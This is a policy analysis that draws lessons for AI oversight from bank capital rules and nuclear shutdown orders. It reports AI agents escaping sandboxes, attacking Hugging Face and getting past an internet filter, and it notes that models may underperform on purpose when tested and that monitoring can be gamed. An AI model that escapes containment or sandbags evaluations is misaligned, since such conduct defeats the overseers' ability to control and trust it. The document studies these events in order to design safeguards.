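Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) failed in March 2023 without first becoming undercapitalised. It served technology start-ups and grew from about $50bn of assets at the start of 2018 to more than $200bn in 2021. It put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose in 2022. SVB had classified most of them as bonds it would hold to maturity, so accounting rules let it leave the losses on those bonds out of its capital.

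At the end of 2022 Silicon Valley Bank (SVB) reported $15.5bn of equity and a leverage ratio of about 8%, well above the 5% it needed. The bonds it had promised to hold to maturity were worth about $15bn less than its books showed. On 8 March 2023 SVB's parent company announced that it had sold other bonds at a loss and needed new capital. The next day customers asked to withdraw $42bn, according to the Federal Reserve OIG's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). California closed the bank on 10 March, with another $100bn of withdrawal requests pending. The insurance fund's estimated loss was $16.1bn.

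Supervisors had 31 findings open against SVB and its parent that day, not counting consumer matters, and twelve required immediate attention. American Action Forum's *A Mea Culpa from the Fed on the Failure of Silicon Valley* puts the total at about three times the number at similar banks. Supervisors issued six findings about SVB's liquidity management in November 2021 but did not downgrade the bank's overall rating until August 2022. Staff told the Federal Reserve's reviewers that they had felt pressure to gather more evidence before acting. They had also dropped a planned agreement with SVB about its computer systems because they thought policymakers would not pursue it. The Federal Reserve (2023) concluded that its supervisors had not acted forcefully enough.

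A rule tied to findings might have worked better, though only by luck. If SVB had been barred from growing whenever an urgent finding was more than six months old, a finding from June 2020 would have stopped its growth that December, when it was about half its later size. That finding concerned unrepaired computer vulnerabilities, which had nothing to do with the collapse. The same rule would presumably have stopped the growth of some sound banks too.

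### The Action Matrix for nuclear plants

The NRC has a system for responding to safety problems that doesn't depend on the operator's finances. Since 2000 it has used a table called the Action Matrix to decide how closely to inspect each reactor and what other action to take. It bases these decisions on inspectors' findings and on figures that operators report every quarter, such as the number of unplanned shutdowns. It grades each finding and figure green, white, yellow or red.

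For many findings, the colour depends on how much the problem raised the yearly probability of damage to the reactor core. An increase between one in a million and one in 100,000 is white. A larger increase is yellow up to one in 10,000 and red above that. The NRC sorts the results into seven areas of safety, such as emergency preparedness.

| Column | What puts a plant there | What the NRC does |
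|---|---|---|
| 1 | Everything is green | Routine inspection |
| 2 | One or two white results in an area | Extra inspection of the cause |
| 3 | Three white results or one yellow in an area | Broader inspection and meetings with senior officials |
| 4 | One red result, several yellow ones, or a long-running serious weakness | Inspection across the plant, and written commitments or an order to improve |
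| 5 | Unacceptable performance | Does not allow the plant to operate |

The NRC's approach is a better model for AI than a capital ratio because it measures danger to outsiders. At the lower levels, a bad result mainly leads to more inspection, so a false alarm does less harm than it would if the NRC restricted the plant immediately.

The NRC's system can be slow, however. In October 2010 operators at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama discovered that a valve needed for emergency cooling had failed, possibly more than a year earlier. The NRC did not make its red finding final until May 2011. The system also relies on decades of engineering data about reactors. Nobody can be nearly as confident in an estimate of the yearly probability that an AI developer's agents will cause a catastrophe.

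### An illustrative ladder for an AI developer

A similar ladder for an AI developer could use three measures of how carefully it operates: containment breaches, the share of agent activity it monitors, and overdue security fixes. A breach here means an agent gets into a system or network it was not authorised to use. The thresholds below are invented for illustration. As with bank capital, the worst result decides the level.

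| Level | Breaches in the past 90 days | Agent activity monitored | Serious security fixes overdue | What the supervisor must do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 99% or more | None | Inspect routinely |
| 2 | One, within the developer's own systems | 95% to 99% | One or two | Require a repair plan within ten days and freeze the computing power available to agents |
| 3 | Two or more within its own systems, or one that reaches the internet | 80% to 95% | Three to five | Stop the affected tests until an inspector agrees that the cause is fixed |
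| 4 | Two or more that reach the internet, or one that enters another organisation's systems | Below 80% | Six or more | Stop all agents that use the models involved |

Capability test results should not raise a developer's level by themselves, since having a powerful model is not misconduct. A careful developer with a dangerous model would stay at level 1. But if a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in well-defended systems without human help, the supervisor would treat any breach or shortfall involving that model as one level more serious.

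The table below applies the ladder, without the adjustment for capability, to what OpenAI has disclosed and what the press has reported about 2026.

| Date | What happened | Level | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | Staff saw agents reach the internet | 3 | Continued testing |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert about an ExploitGym run | 3, or 4 if an inspector found a second escape | Let the run continue |
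| 5 July | Staff found that agents controlled Artifactory | At least 3 | Resumed cyber tests on 7 July |
| 10 to 13 July | Agents attacked Hugging Face | 4 | Connected the attack with its agents on 20 July and stopped the main model on 25 July |
| 20 September | An agent in training got past an internet filter and queried an outside chatbot | 4 | Stopped the run and then paused other work |

The September incident comes from the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

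The most useful trigger would have been the one in May. If OpenAI had reported that breach and the affected tests included its cyber tests, it would have needed an inspector's agreement to resume them on 7 July. The inspector might have agreed, since OpenAI had blocked the flaws it knew about. Level 4 would have come too late to prevent the attack, because OpenAI did not learn until a week afterwards that its own agents were responsible, but it would have stopped the main model on 20 July instead of 25 July.

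This exercise makes the ladder look more effective than it should, because anyone who sets thresholds after an accident can make them trigger in time. The levels in the table also depend entirely on breaches, because OpenAI has not published the other two measures, the share of agent activity it monitored and a list of overdue fixes.

### How each measure could fail

Restrictions based on breach counts penalize developers that look for breaches. If a careful developer detects 90% of its ten breaches and a careless one detects 20% of its 30, the careful developer reports nine and the other only six. A supervisor could reduce the problem by treating a promptly reported breach more leniently than one its inspectors discover. The NRC does something similar when it excludes from the Action Matrix an old design fault that an operator found through voluntary effort and is fixing.

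Reports of breaches can also arrive late. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). A ladder would have put Anthropic at level 4 after the first breach, but only if someone had reported it then.

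A developer could easily inflate the share of activity it monitors by recording everything its agents do and running a weak automated check over the records. OpenAI had records of its agents' message board but failed to understand them in time. High average coverage can still leave a serious gap, since 99% coverage of 1,200 agents could leave 12 unwatched. Inspectors would learn more by planting fake escapes and counting how many the developer notices.

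A developer can shorten its list of overdue fixes by calling a serious flaw minor or by giving itself longer to repair it. SVB similarly kept losses on its bonds out of its capital by the way it classified them. Counting overdue fixes also discourages a security team from looking for flaws, since each one it finds could become overdue. The count also excludes flaws that nobody has found, so it would have missed those OpenAI's agents used in July.

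Capability test results depend on how hard the tester tries. A developer can give a model too little time or poor tools, and a model may deliberately do badly if it can tell it is being tested. Results can also come months after staff start using a model internally. Unlike measuring a bank's capital, testing a model can be dangerous, as the attack on Hugging Face showed. A supervisor that demanded frequent capability tests would first have to inspect the sandbox used for them.

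Supervisors should also be careful about counting emergency stops against a developer. When the NRC introduced its quarterly indicators, people in the nuclear industry worried that counting manual shutdowns would make operators hesitate to shut a reactor down. An engineer who stops a suspicious training run shouldn't have to worry that the stop will help move her employer to a level with tighter restrictions.

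### The developers' own thresholds

AI developers already have their own ladders of restrictions, based mainly on what their models can do. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model rated High needs safeguards before release, and one rated Critical also needs them during development. A model is rated Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help.

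OpenAI said on 7 August 2026 that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra was Critical in cybersecurity, the highest level of its framework. It confirmed the rating on 1 September, as it explains in *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing the model two days later. The public version refuses advanced cyber requests, and OpenAI limited the full capabilities to a small group of testers. The rating therefore changed the terms of the release but did not prevent it. That may have been sensible, but OpenAI wrote the threshold, ran the framework and decided its safeguards were good enough, and no American agency had to agree.

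A developer can change the consequences of reaching a threshold in its own policy, as Anthropic did. Its Responsible Scaling Policy had committed the company to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that under the new policy Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

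A serious argument for this change is that if a careful developer stops while its less careful rivals continue, the most capable models may end up with the people least likely to handle them safely. The 2025 version of OpenAI's framework similarly allows the company to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. But frontier developers nearly always have close rivals, so such an exception could apply almost whenever a pause would be expensive.

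California's SB 53 gives these policies some legal force by requiring large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. But unlike a bank that is about to become undercapitalised under section 1831o, a developer can rewrite the rules it has to follow, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

### When an outside body must act on the number

If every developer had to stop at the same threshold, stopping would not put any of them behind its domestic rivals. That would answer much of the argument for Anthropic's change of policy, though foreign developers could still continue. A rule like the one for banks would also restrict the activity when officials are unsure, because the restriction applies unless the supervisor explains in writing why it should not. With a discretionary power, the activity continues until the supervisor acts.

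The developer, however, would have much more reason to dispute the measurement. OpenAI had little to lose by calling Astra Critical, because the label did not stop it from releasing the model. If the label had automatically halted a product worth billions of dollars, staff would have been under pressure to find that Astra fell just short. A supervisor would need its own testers and the power to act when a developer "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold. Without that power, a developer could delay restrictions by leaving a test unfinished.

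Companies would also lobby to loosen the thresholds. Small American banks can choose to meet a single leverage ratio in place of the usual tests for being well capitalised, and regulators have since lowered it from 9% to 8%, according to the FDIC's *Agencies Finalize Changes to Community Bank Leverage Ratio*. The change may be reasonable, but it shows that agencies can move the thresholds they are supposed to enforce. Congress limited that discretion for the most severe category of bank by writing into law that the critical capital level can't be lower than 2% of assets. A legislature could also fix the most severe threshold for AI developers in law, for instance by requiring a stop whenever a developer's agents break into another organisation.

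The other thresholds would be much harder to set. GAO could compare nearly 300 failed banks with thousands of healthy ones. Only a handful of frontier developers exist, and they disclose few incidents, so the first thresholds would be guesses. That is a reason to make the automatic consequences mild at the lower levels, such as an inspection or a halt to one test, and to let officials go further when they see a danger that the measurements don't reflect. The bank rule also lets supervisors go further, because it sets the minimum they must do and leaves their other powers intact.

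Prompt corrective action would have to work much faster for AI than it does for banks. SVB collapsed within two days of its parent's announcement, and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face over four days, so quarterly figures and a 90-day deadline would be useless at the most severe level of an AI scheme. Developers would have to report serious breaches within hours, and the supervisor would need the power to stop the agents the same day.

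## Emergency shutdown orders for nuclear reactors

A company needs a federal licence to run a nuclear reactor, so the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can stop the reactor by suspending the licence, whether or not the company is solvent. The NRC issues a licence for each reactor and writes limits into it. For example, the licence for the first reactor at the Surry plant in Virginia allowed its owner to produce up to 2,441 megawatts of heat (Denton, 1979).

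A licence also changes what officials have to prove. A bank supervisor who wants to stop a practice must show that it is unsafe. The NRC lets a reactor run only while it has reasonable assurance that the owner will operate it safely. It can therefore act when it loses that assurance, even if it can't show that an accident is likely.

### How an order takes effect

The procedure is in the eCFR's *§ 2.202 Orders*. NRC staff serve the owner with an order in which they describe a violation, a potentially hazardous condition or some other sufficient reason to act, and state what they propose to do. The owner has 20 days to answer under oath and can demand a hearing. It can ordinarily contest the order before it takes effect.

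NRC staff can make an order take effect immediately if public health, safety or interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful. They must state their reasons in the order. The NRC can therefore act immediately against deliberate misconduct even when it poses no urgent danger.

The owner can then ask the presiding official to set aside the order's immediate effect. It must argue, with affidavits or other evidence, that the order rests on "mere suspicion, unfounded allegations, or error". Staff have five days to reply. *Hearings on Challenges to the Immediate Effectiveness of Orders* (NRC, 2015) clarified that the owner must produce its evidence first, but the staff must persuade the presiding official. To do so, the staff need only "adequate evidence", a standard close to the probable cause that police need for an arrest.

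The presiding official can't suspend the order while considering the motion to set it aside, and even a ruling for the owner has no effect until the NRC's commissioners have acted on it. A bank, by contrast, can challenge a temporary cease-and-desist order directly in a district court. The full hearing on a reactor order, which decides whether the order was justified, comes later. The NRC must hold it quickly but can delay it for good cause. The NRC introduced the motion to set aside in 1992, so the companies whose reactors it shut in 1979 and 1987 could not use it.

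### An error in earthquake calculations

In March 1979 the NRC ordered five reactors shut because of an arithmetic error. An earthquake shakes a pipe sideways and up and down at the same time. Stone & Webster, an engineering firm that helped design all five reactors, had used a computer program that added the two loads with their signs, so a load in one direction could cancel a load in the other. If sideways shaking put a load of 10 on a pipe support and vertical shaking put a load of −8 on it, the program would calculate a total load of 2. But the two loads do not reliably cancel, so engineers should have added their sizes, which gives 18, or taken √(10² + 8²), which gives about 12.8. A support designed for a load of 2 could therefore face six to nine times as much.

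The NRC had been asking about the problem for months before a meeting on 8 March 1979 made clear how serious it was. In October 1978, Stone & Webster told the owner of the Beaver Valley plant in Pennsylvania about errors it had found while checking the effect of some overweight valves. According to a chronology that the NRC (1979) sent to Congress, an inspector telephoned the plant on four days to ask for an explanation. The owner's December report defended the old method as acceptable for a plant of that age.

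Beaver Valley's owner stopped the reactor the next day. NRC staff spent three days at Stone & Webster's offices checking calculations, and on 13 March the NRC issued the orders, which gave owners 48 hours to shut down. Beaver Valley had already stopped and Surry's second reactor was down for repairs, so the orders forced at most three reactors to stop. Before restarting, each owner had to redo the calculations with a sound method and fix any parts that did not pass.

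The outages lasted much longer than the staff's best-case estimates. Kenneke's *Answers to Commissioner Ahearne's Questions* (1979) gave those estimates in April, along with the cost of replacing each reactor's power. The NRC's *Responses to Questions in June 26, 1979 Letter from Senator Gary Hart* gives the dates on which the agency let the reactors run.

| Reactor | Best-case restart | NRC allowed it to run | Replacement power, per day |
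|---|---|---|---|
| Maine Yankee | End of April | 24 May | $450,000 |
| Beaver Valley 1 | Mid to late May | August | $160,000 |
| FitzPatrick | Late May or early June | 14 August | $435,000 |
| Surry 1 | Late May or early June | 22 August | $340,000 |

At those rates, replacement power for the four reactors cost roughly $180m. Kenneke found that nobody at the NRC or the companies was weighing that cost against the risk of letting the reactors run. An Associated Press story in the Fort Myers News-Press, *Five large nuclear power plants being shut down* (1979), reported that the NRC could not consider the economic effects of its safety decisions.

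Harm was also unlikely. Harold Denton, the NRC official who signed the Surry orders, told Congress that each plant's yearly chance of an earthquake stronger than it was designed to withstand was between one in 1,000 and one in 10,000. Over a five-month outage, that works out to at most one in 2,400. The NRC warned that such estimates could be wrong by more than a factor of ten, and a weaker earthquake might also have broken badly supported pipes. Even so, an official who had to show that harm was "likely", as the 2026 banking rule requires, could not have issued these orders. The NRC issued them because a single earthquake could have broken the pipes that cooled a reactor and disabled the emergency system meant to deal with that break.

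Stone & Webster's witnesses told Congress that milder measures would have been enough. The NRC replied that running at lower power would not have reduced the stress on the pipes, that nobody could forecast an earthquake, and that extra staff might not have been able to do much after one.

The choice of reactors was harder to defend. About two dozen plants had used some version of the faulty method, half of them extensively. The owner of the Brunswick plant in North Carolina shut its two reactors voluntarily, but many others kept running, often because the error affected only a few pipes. Then, on 28 March, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. The NRC allowed some reactors by the same manufacturer to keep operating for weeks while their owners modified them. It later told Senator Hart that the earthquake risk had seemed at least as high as the risk of another accident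 like Three Mile Island, which would have required several failures in sequence. That argument is reasonable, but it might not have convinced a company that had to shut its reactor because of earthquake risk.

Kenneke also noticed that owners were doing extra calculations to avoid changing any hardware. They apparently feared that a physical change would require a hearing before restart and so prolong the outage. A right to a hearing can discourage repairs if the firm must wait for the hearing before resuming work.

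### Operators asleep at Peach Bottom

In 1987 the NRC shut the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania because of how its staff behaved. It received a tip on 24 March that control room operators were sleeping on duty, confirmed this, and issued an immediately effective order on 31 March. The owner had 36 hours to shut down the one reactor that was running. NRC's *Information Notice No. 87-21* (1987) reports that staff had periodically slept or otherwise neglected their duties for at least five months, especially on the shift from 11pm to 7am. Managers either knew and condoned it or should have known. *Proposed Enforcement Actions Against Philadelphia Electric Company* (Stello, 1988) reports that some operators had also played video games.

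The NRC had already tried warnings and fines. An inspector saw an operator apparently asleep in June 1985. The NRC fined Philadelphia Electric $200,000 in June 1986 after an error with the control rods, and $50,000 in February 1987 over the dismissal of an employee. A senior official had also written to the company's chairman about the operators' complacency. Operators continued to sleep on duty despite these measures. The company was solvent and could treat fines of that size as a minor business expense.

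The order required Philadelphia Electric to keep both reactors cold and to submit a plan for running the plant safely before proposing a restart. The NRC's *Safety Evaluation Report on the Philadelphia Electric Company's Plan for Restart* (1988) describes what followed. The company sent its first plan in August 1987. In October the NRC objected that the plan did not address the company's failure to find and fix its own problems. The company reorganised its nuclear business and submitted another plan. In January 1988 the head of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body, reported to the company's board on the restart. In March the chief executive and the president retired, and the company moved the head of its nuclear business to a construction project. The NRC accepted a revised plan in October 1988.

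The NRC only had to withhold approval to restart while the company paid for the outage. It did not order any of these executives to leave or have to prove misconduct against them. The top managers left within a year of the order, though their retirements may have had other causes too, whereas the OCC failed to ban one Wells Fargo risk officer in almost five years. By March 1989 Philadelphia Electric had replaced managers at every level from shift manager to chief executive, and about half the new managers came from outside the company.

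The NRC added fines in August 1988. Los Angeles Times' *A-Plant Faces Record Fine of $1.25 Million* calls the proposed penalty on the company the largest in the agency's history, and 33 operators faced fines of $500 to $1,000 each. Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* puts the company's cost from the outage at about $250m, which is 200 times its fine. NRC staff decided against suspending the remaining operators' licences because those operators had admitted what they did and been retrained, and the plant needed their experience.

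In April 1989 the commissioners voted 3–0 to let the plant restart, almost 25 months after the order. On-site inspectors had told one commissioner that they saw no significant obstacle to restarting, but that attitudes would take longer to change. The commissioner worried that four of the six new shift managers were due to move to other jobs within ten months. The NRC formally ended the order's requirements that October.

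GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) judged the NRC's restart decisions reasonable but said the agency needed criteria for making them. Without criteria, a company can't know how much reform will be enough. But the NRC could reject a plan that answered every complaint on paper without showing that managers had learned to notice problems. An AI law would probably need some fixed conditions, such as the repaired controls passing an outside test, and some room for judgment about the people in charge.

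### The order the NRC did not issue at Davis-Besse

In 2001 the NRC drafted an order to shut down the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio, but accepted a promise from its owner, FirstEnergy, instead of issuing the order. Engineers had found cracks at similar plants in the nozzles, the metal tubes that carry control rods through the lid of the reactor vessel. In August the NRC asked the owners of the most vulnerable plants to inspect their nozzles by 31 December. FirstEnergy wanted to wait until it refuelled the reactor the following spring.

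An early draft of the NRC's *Order Modifying License* (2001) would have taken effect immediately. In a later version with the same title (NRC, 2001), staff moved the date to 31 December and planned to remove every passage about urgency. An NRC staff memo (2001) noted that FirstEnergy could avoid an order by committing to shut down and inspect by that date. FirstEnergy offered 16 February 2002 instead, and the NRC agreed.

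In March 2002 workers at Davis-Besse found that acid in leaking coolant had eaten a hole about six inches deep in the reactor's steel lid. Only a thin stainless steel lining held back coolant at very high pressure. In Ideastream's *Davis Besse documentary* (2002), an NRC official called it "unprecedented degradation in a critical barrier". The reactor had run for an extra 47 days in roughly that condition, and it then stayed shut for two years.

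That December, the NRC's Inspector General reported that staff had allowed the delay largely because they were worried about the financial effect on FirstEnergy, according to ENR. The Inspector General accepted that considering the cost fitted an agency goal of reducing unnecessary burdens on owners. But the August request was meant to get inspections done by the end of the year, according to the finding reproduced by the NRC (2003). The Inspector General also thought the NRC had informally begun to demand absolute proof of a safety problem before shutting a plant.

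Richard Meserve, the NRC's chairman, called the report "seriously inaccurate and misleading" in the agency's reply. The NRC had a technical case for waiting. In November 2001 its staff acknowledged that the risk might exceed the usual guidelines but judged that it would not be undue, according to a passage quoted by NIRS, an anti-nuclear group. The staff were thinking about cracked nozzles, not a hole in the lid, and FirstEnergy had misled them about its past inspections.

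In 2004 GAO criticised the decision on different grounds. It found that the NRC's oversight had not produced accurate information about the plant's condition. The NRC also had no specific guidance on when to shut down a plant, so staff had used guidance written for other decisions. GAO's consultants doubted the resulting risk estimate. The NRC disagreed that it needed new guidance on shutdowns.

Meserve's defence is fairly strong on what the staff knew, but weaker on how they should have handled the uncertainty. FirstEnergy had not shown that the nozzles were sound, and under a licence that uncertainty was supposed to count against the owner, as it had in 1979. Instead, the staff acted as though they had to justify the order and could negotiate over weeks of further operation.

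### What makes the power work

Shutdown orders are rare because owners usually shut their reactors down before the NRC orders them to. Beaver Valley's owner did so four days before the order. In 1985 the Tennessee Valley Authority shut down all five of its reactors under pressure from the NRC, and one did not run again until 2007. After such a shutdown, the NRC often sends a letter recording the owner's promises, including a promise not to restart without the NRC's agreement. The letter has much the same effect as an order, and the owner avoids a public fight it would probably lose. The NRC used such a letter at Davis-Besse after the hole in the reactor vessel head was discovered.

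The threat of an order is credible partly because the NRC posts at least two full-time resident inspectors at most sites. In November 1979 a resident inspector at Beaver Valley found that the plant had broken one of its written operating limits, and the NRC responded with proposed fines and a change to the licence. But resident inspectors miss things. The NRC learned about staff sleeping on the job at Peach Bottom from a tip, after at least five months, and its inspectors at Davis-Besse did not discover the hole. The agency limits how long an inspector can stay at one site so that inspectors don't get too close to the people they watch.

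Inspectors also need specialists to support them. In 1979, NRC staff could read Stone & Webster's calculations in a weekend and see what was wrong. They then had Brookhaven National Laboratory independently solve sample problems to check the programs that the owners used for the new calculations.

Written operating limits can remove the need for a shutdown order. According to a 2003 statement by NIRS, Davis-Besse's limits required it to begin shutting down within six hours of determining that the reactor was leaking, and to be cold within 30 hours. Nobody had to find that the public was in danger. But the deadline started only when someone confirmed a leak, and FirstEnergy was postponing the inspection that would have done so. A limit should therefore also require a shutdown when the operator has failed to check.

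Finally, reactors have a well-understood safe state, called cold shutdown. The nuclear reaction has stopped and the coolant is below its boiling point, so it is no longer under high pressure. The fuel still gives off heat and needs cooling, but the danger is much smaller and engineers know how to manage it. The NRC could order Peach Bottom into that state without trusting its managers to work out what to do next.

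### Whether the model fits an AI developer

An AI regulator as fast as the NRC could have stopped the tests that led to the Hugging Face attack. The NRC issued the 1979 orders five days after the meeting that revealed the error, and the Peach Bottom order a week after the tip. If someone had told such a regulator about the alert of 27 June 2026, an order issued as quickly as the Peach Bottom order would have stopped the tests by 6 July, two days before the agents got out again. OpenAI would also have needed the regulator's permission to resume the tests, instead of restarting them on its own.

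The United States has no general operating licence for AI models, so a regulator would need a different legal power to order a stop. The regulator would probably have to show that the model was dangerous, since the developer would not have had to show that it was safe. Congress could create a licence, but it would be harder to define than a reactor licence, because a reactor stays in one place and its design changes slowly, while a developer may modify a model every few weeks. Officials might do better to license the developer and its test facilities than to approve every version of every model.

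No American agency stations inspectors at AI developers either. An inspector at OpenAI could have read the alert of 27 June and asked why the run was continuing. But one or two people could not watch thousands of agents. The inspectors would need good monitoring software, access to the logs, and colleagues who could rerun a test independently, as Brookhaven did with the earthquake calculations. The government would have to compete with the developers to hire those specialists.

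The lack of agreed operating limits is probably easier to fix, at least for containment. A rule that stops a test when agents reach the internet, like the one in the illustrative ladder, does not require a theory of when AI becomes dangerous. A limit on a model's capabilities would be much harder to write, because while the NRC can calculate how an earthquake will affect a pipe, nobody can yet calculate how new tools will affect what a model does.

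An AI model is in one respect easier to shut down than a reactor, because a stored model does nothing and doesn't need cooling. In July 2026 the agents ran on models that OpenAI operated. Stopping those models would have stopped the agents from making further decisions, but any code they had left on Hugging Face's servers could have kept running.

A much more serious difference is that AI models can be copied. The NRC did not have to worry that Philadelphia Electric would quickly start a second Peach Bottom elsewhere. If a thief, a customer or an escaped agent has a copy of a model, an order to the developer doesn't affect that copy, and if the developer has published the model, the order may achieve very little. A shutdown order therefore works best before release, while the developer still holds every copy. Security against theft is part of the shutdown power, because the order's effectiveness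 depends on the developer's control over its files.

Customers might also find an AI model harder to replace than a reactor. When the NRC acted in 1979, electricity companies could buy or generate power elsewhere. On Kenneke's figures, each affected region still had between 18% and 31% more capacity than it expected to need that summer. Nobody measures a similar reserve for AI. Rival developers might not have enough spare computing power to take on OpenAI's users at short notice, and a hospital or software company that had built its systems around one model would need time to test another. A regulator could require important customers to keep a tested alternative. An order that stopped only internal tests would avoid most of this problem, and it would have been enough in July.

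The money at stake could make officials hesitate, as it apparently did at Davis-Besse. Peach Bottom's two-year outage cost about $250m, less than three days of OpenAI's expected 2026 revenue, or about a week's after adjusting for inflation. If an order covered a developer's main product, the developer would have far more reason to seek a delay than FirstEnergy, which asked for six weeks.

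## Acting before a hearing: what courts allow

The US Constitution bars federal and state governments from taking property without due process of law, which normally means giving the owner notice and a hearing first. Courts make an exception for emergencies. If officials ordered a developer to stop its agents immediately, the developer would probably argue that there was no emergency, or that the hearing came too late.

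### Three factors

Courts usually settle such disputes with a test from the U.S. Supreme Court's *Mathews v. Eldridge*, decided in 1976. George Eldridge had lost his Social Security disability payments without first getting a hearing at which he could present evidence. The Court weighed three factors:

- the private interest, meaning what the person or firm stands to lose
- the risk that officials will make a mistake under the existing procedure, and how far more procedure would reduce it
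- the government's interest, including the public's need for quick action and the cost of extra hearings

In *Mathews v. Eldridge*, the Supreme Court allowed the government to stop disability benefits before a hearing, partly because a claimant who later won would receive the missed payments in full. A developer that won a later hearing could restart its work but would rarely recover its losses from the stoppage.

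Judges don't put numbers on these factors. Still, a rough inequality shows how they interact. Leaving aside the cost of the hearing itself, the government should act first if

*h* × *H* > *e* × *L*

where *h* is the probability of harm during the time an earlier hearing would take, *H* is the size of that harm, *e* is the probability that the order is a mistake an earlier hearing would have caught, and *L* is what a mistaken order costs the firm before a later hearing corrects it.

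### A savings association, a coal mine and a bank president

On 20 May 1946 federal officials seized the Long Beach Federal Savings and Loan Association in California without notice and put a conservator in charge. They said its managers were running it unlawfully and unsafely, and alleged, among other things, that records had been falsified and that a director had taken a $50,000 cashier's cheque during an examination. Officials agreed to hold a hearing afterwards, but shareholders sued and obtained an injunction blocking it. No hearing had taken place when the Supreme Court ruled, thirteen months after the seizure.

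In *Fahey v. Mallonee* (1947), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the seizure of a savings association, Long Beach Federal, before a hearing. Justice Robert Jackson called the procedure "drastic" but thought a savings association could not maintain its credit while officials investigated it. Officials had also seized banks this way for so long that custom helped to define when they could do it. And Long Beach had accepted a federal charter under the law that allowed the seizure, so it could not keep the charter and reject the conditions.

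Only the first of these reasons applies easily to AI. A warning could give a developer's employee time to delete logs or copy a model, much as it could start a run on a bank. But governments have no established custom of seizing AI developers, and no developer holds a federal charter. Jackson contrasted banking with "uncharted fields", where Congress might have less freedom to let officials write the rules.

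A closer precedent for a stop order is *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), in which the U.S. Supreme Court upheld a law on immediate mine closures. In 1972 a dam of coal waste collapsed at Buffalo Creek in West Virginia, killing more than 120 people. Congress later required the Interior Secretary to halt all or part of a mine at once if an inspection found a violation that put the public in immediate danger or threatened serious environmental harm. The mine's operator could ask for temporary relief, get an answer within five days, and go to court if the Secretary refused. The order expired after 30 days unless officials held a public hearing at or near the mine.

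The trial judge had found the law's criteria too subjective and wanted officials to answer within 24 hours. Inspectors had issued three orders against one company that officials later overturned, after it had lost a good deal of money. The Supreme Court thought those reversals showed that the review procedure worked, but said a pattern of abuse by an agency might lead to a different result. The Court also found the criteria specific enough. The law defined the danger as one that could reasonably be expected to cause substantial physical harm to people outside the mine before the operator could fix it. That wording would need few changes for an AI law, because it already covers harm to outsiders.

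A stop order also takes less from a firm than a seizure does. In *Concerned Citizens of Appalachia, Inc. v. Andrus* (1980), the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Tennessee made this point about the same mining law, noting that the government did not take physical control of anyone's property.

The third case concerned a person's job. A grand jury indicted Mallen, the president of a small bank in Iowa, in December 1986 for making false statements to the FDIC. The FDIC served an order suspending him on 26 January 1987. He asked for a hearing four days later, and the agency set one for 18 February, 19 days after his request. Mallen sued before it took place. The trial judge rejected his argument that the FDIC had to give him a hearing before suspending him, but blocked the suspension anyway, partly because the law allowed up to 90 days between his request and a decision, which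 the judge found too long. By the time the case reached the Supreme Court, Mallen no longer claimed a right to a hearing before suspension.

In *Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation v. Mallen* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously upheld the FDIC's suspension of an indicted banker before a hearing. The Court reasoned that depositors and public confidence needed protection, and that a careful decision could reasonably take 90 days. It gave the most weight to the fact that a grand jury, an independent body, had already found probable cause that Mallen had committed a crime. An earlier version of the law gave suspended bankers no hearing at all, and a lower court ruled it unconstitutional in 1976.

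An AI supervisor would need a substitute for the grand jury. Logs that the developer accepts as genuine might be enough, and so might a finding by an outside evaluator that does not report to the official signing the order.

### Anthropic's case against the Pentagon

A federal judge has applied the *Mathews* factors to a frontier AI developer, Anthropic. The company had refused to let the Department of War (the Defense Department) use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026 the administration labelled the company a supply chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

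In August 2026, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California held that the government had denied Anthropic due process (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*). Anthropic estimated that the government's measures would cost it billions of dollars that year. The government's analysis was a four-page memorandum. The government mainly feared that Anthropic might disable or alter a model during a military operation, but Anthropic showed that it had no technical means of doing so once the model was deployed. Lin thought the company could easily have cleared this up if officials had asked.

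The government also failed to show any urgency. Officials kept negotiating with Anthropic after the designation and told it that a deal was "very close". Similarly, if an AI supervisor had learned in late May 2026 that OpenAI's agents were reaching the internet and had waited until July to stop them, it could hardly have claimed that there was no time for a hearing.

In April, however, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to block a parallel designation under a different statute while the case over it continued, though it agreed that the case needed a speedy decision (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*, 2026).

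### Two invented orders

Suppose Congress has created an AI supervisor and given it power to issue immediately effective orders. It issues these two:

| | 72-hour stop | Open-ended stop |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | The developer's own logs show that agents reached the internet from a sealed test | An official forecasts that the next model will be able to escape any sandbox |
| Activity stopped | That test and any others in the same sandbox | All training of the next model |
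| Chance to object | Answer to written objections within 24 hours | Hearing on request, with no deadline |
| End | Automatic, unless the supervisor wins an extension at a hearing | When the official is satisfied that the model is safe |

The first order would very probably survive a court challenge. The breach has already happened, and the developer's own records confirm it. The firm loses little and can get a hearing almost at once. If the stop idles a tenth of a research programme the size of OpenAI's in 2025, it wastes about $16m. Even with a 5% chance that the order is a mistake, the expected loss from error is about $0.8m. A 1% chance of a $1bn attack during the time a hearing would take is an expected loss of $10m, more than ten times as much.

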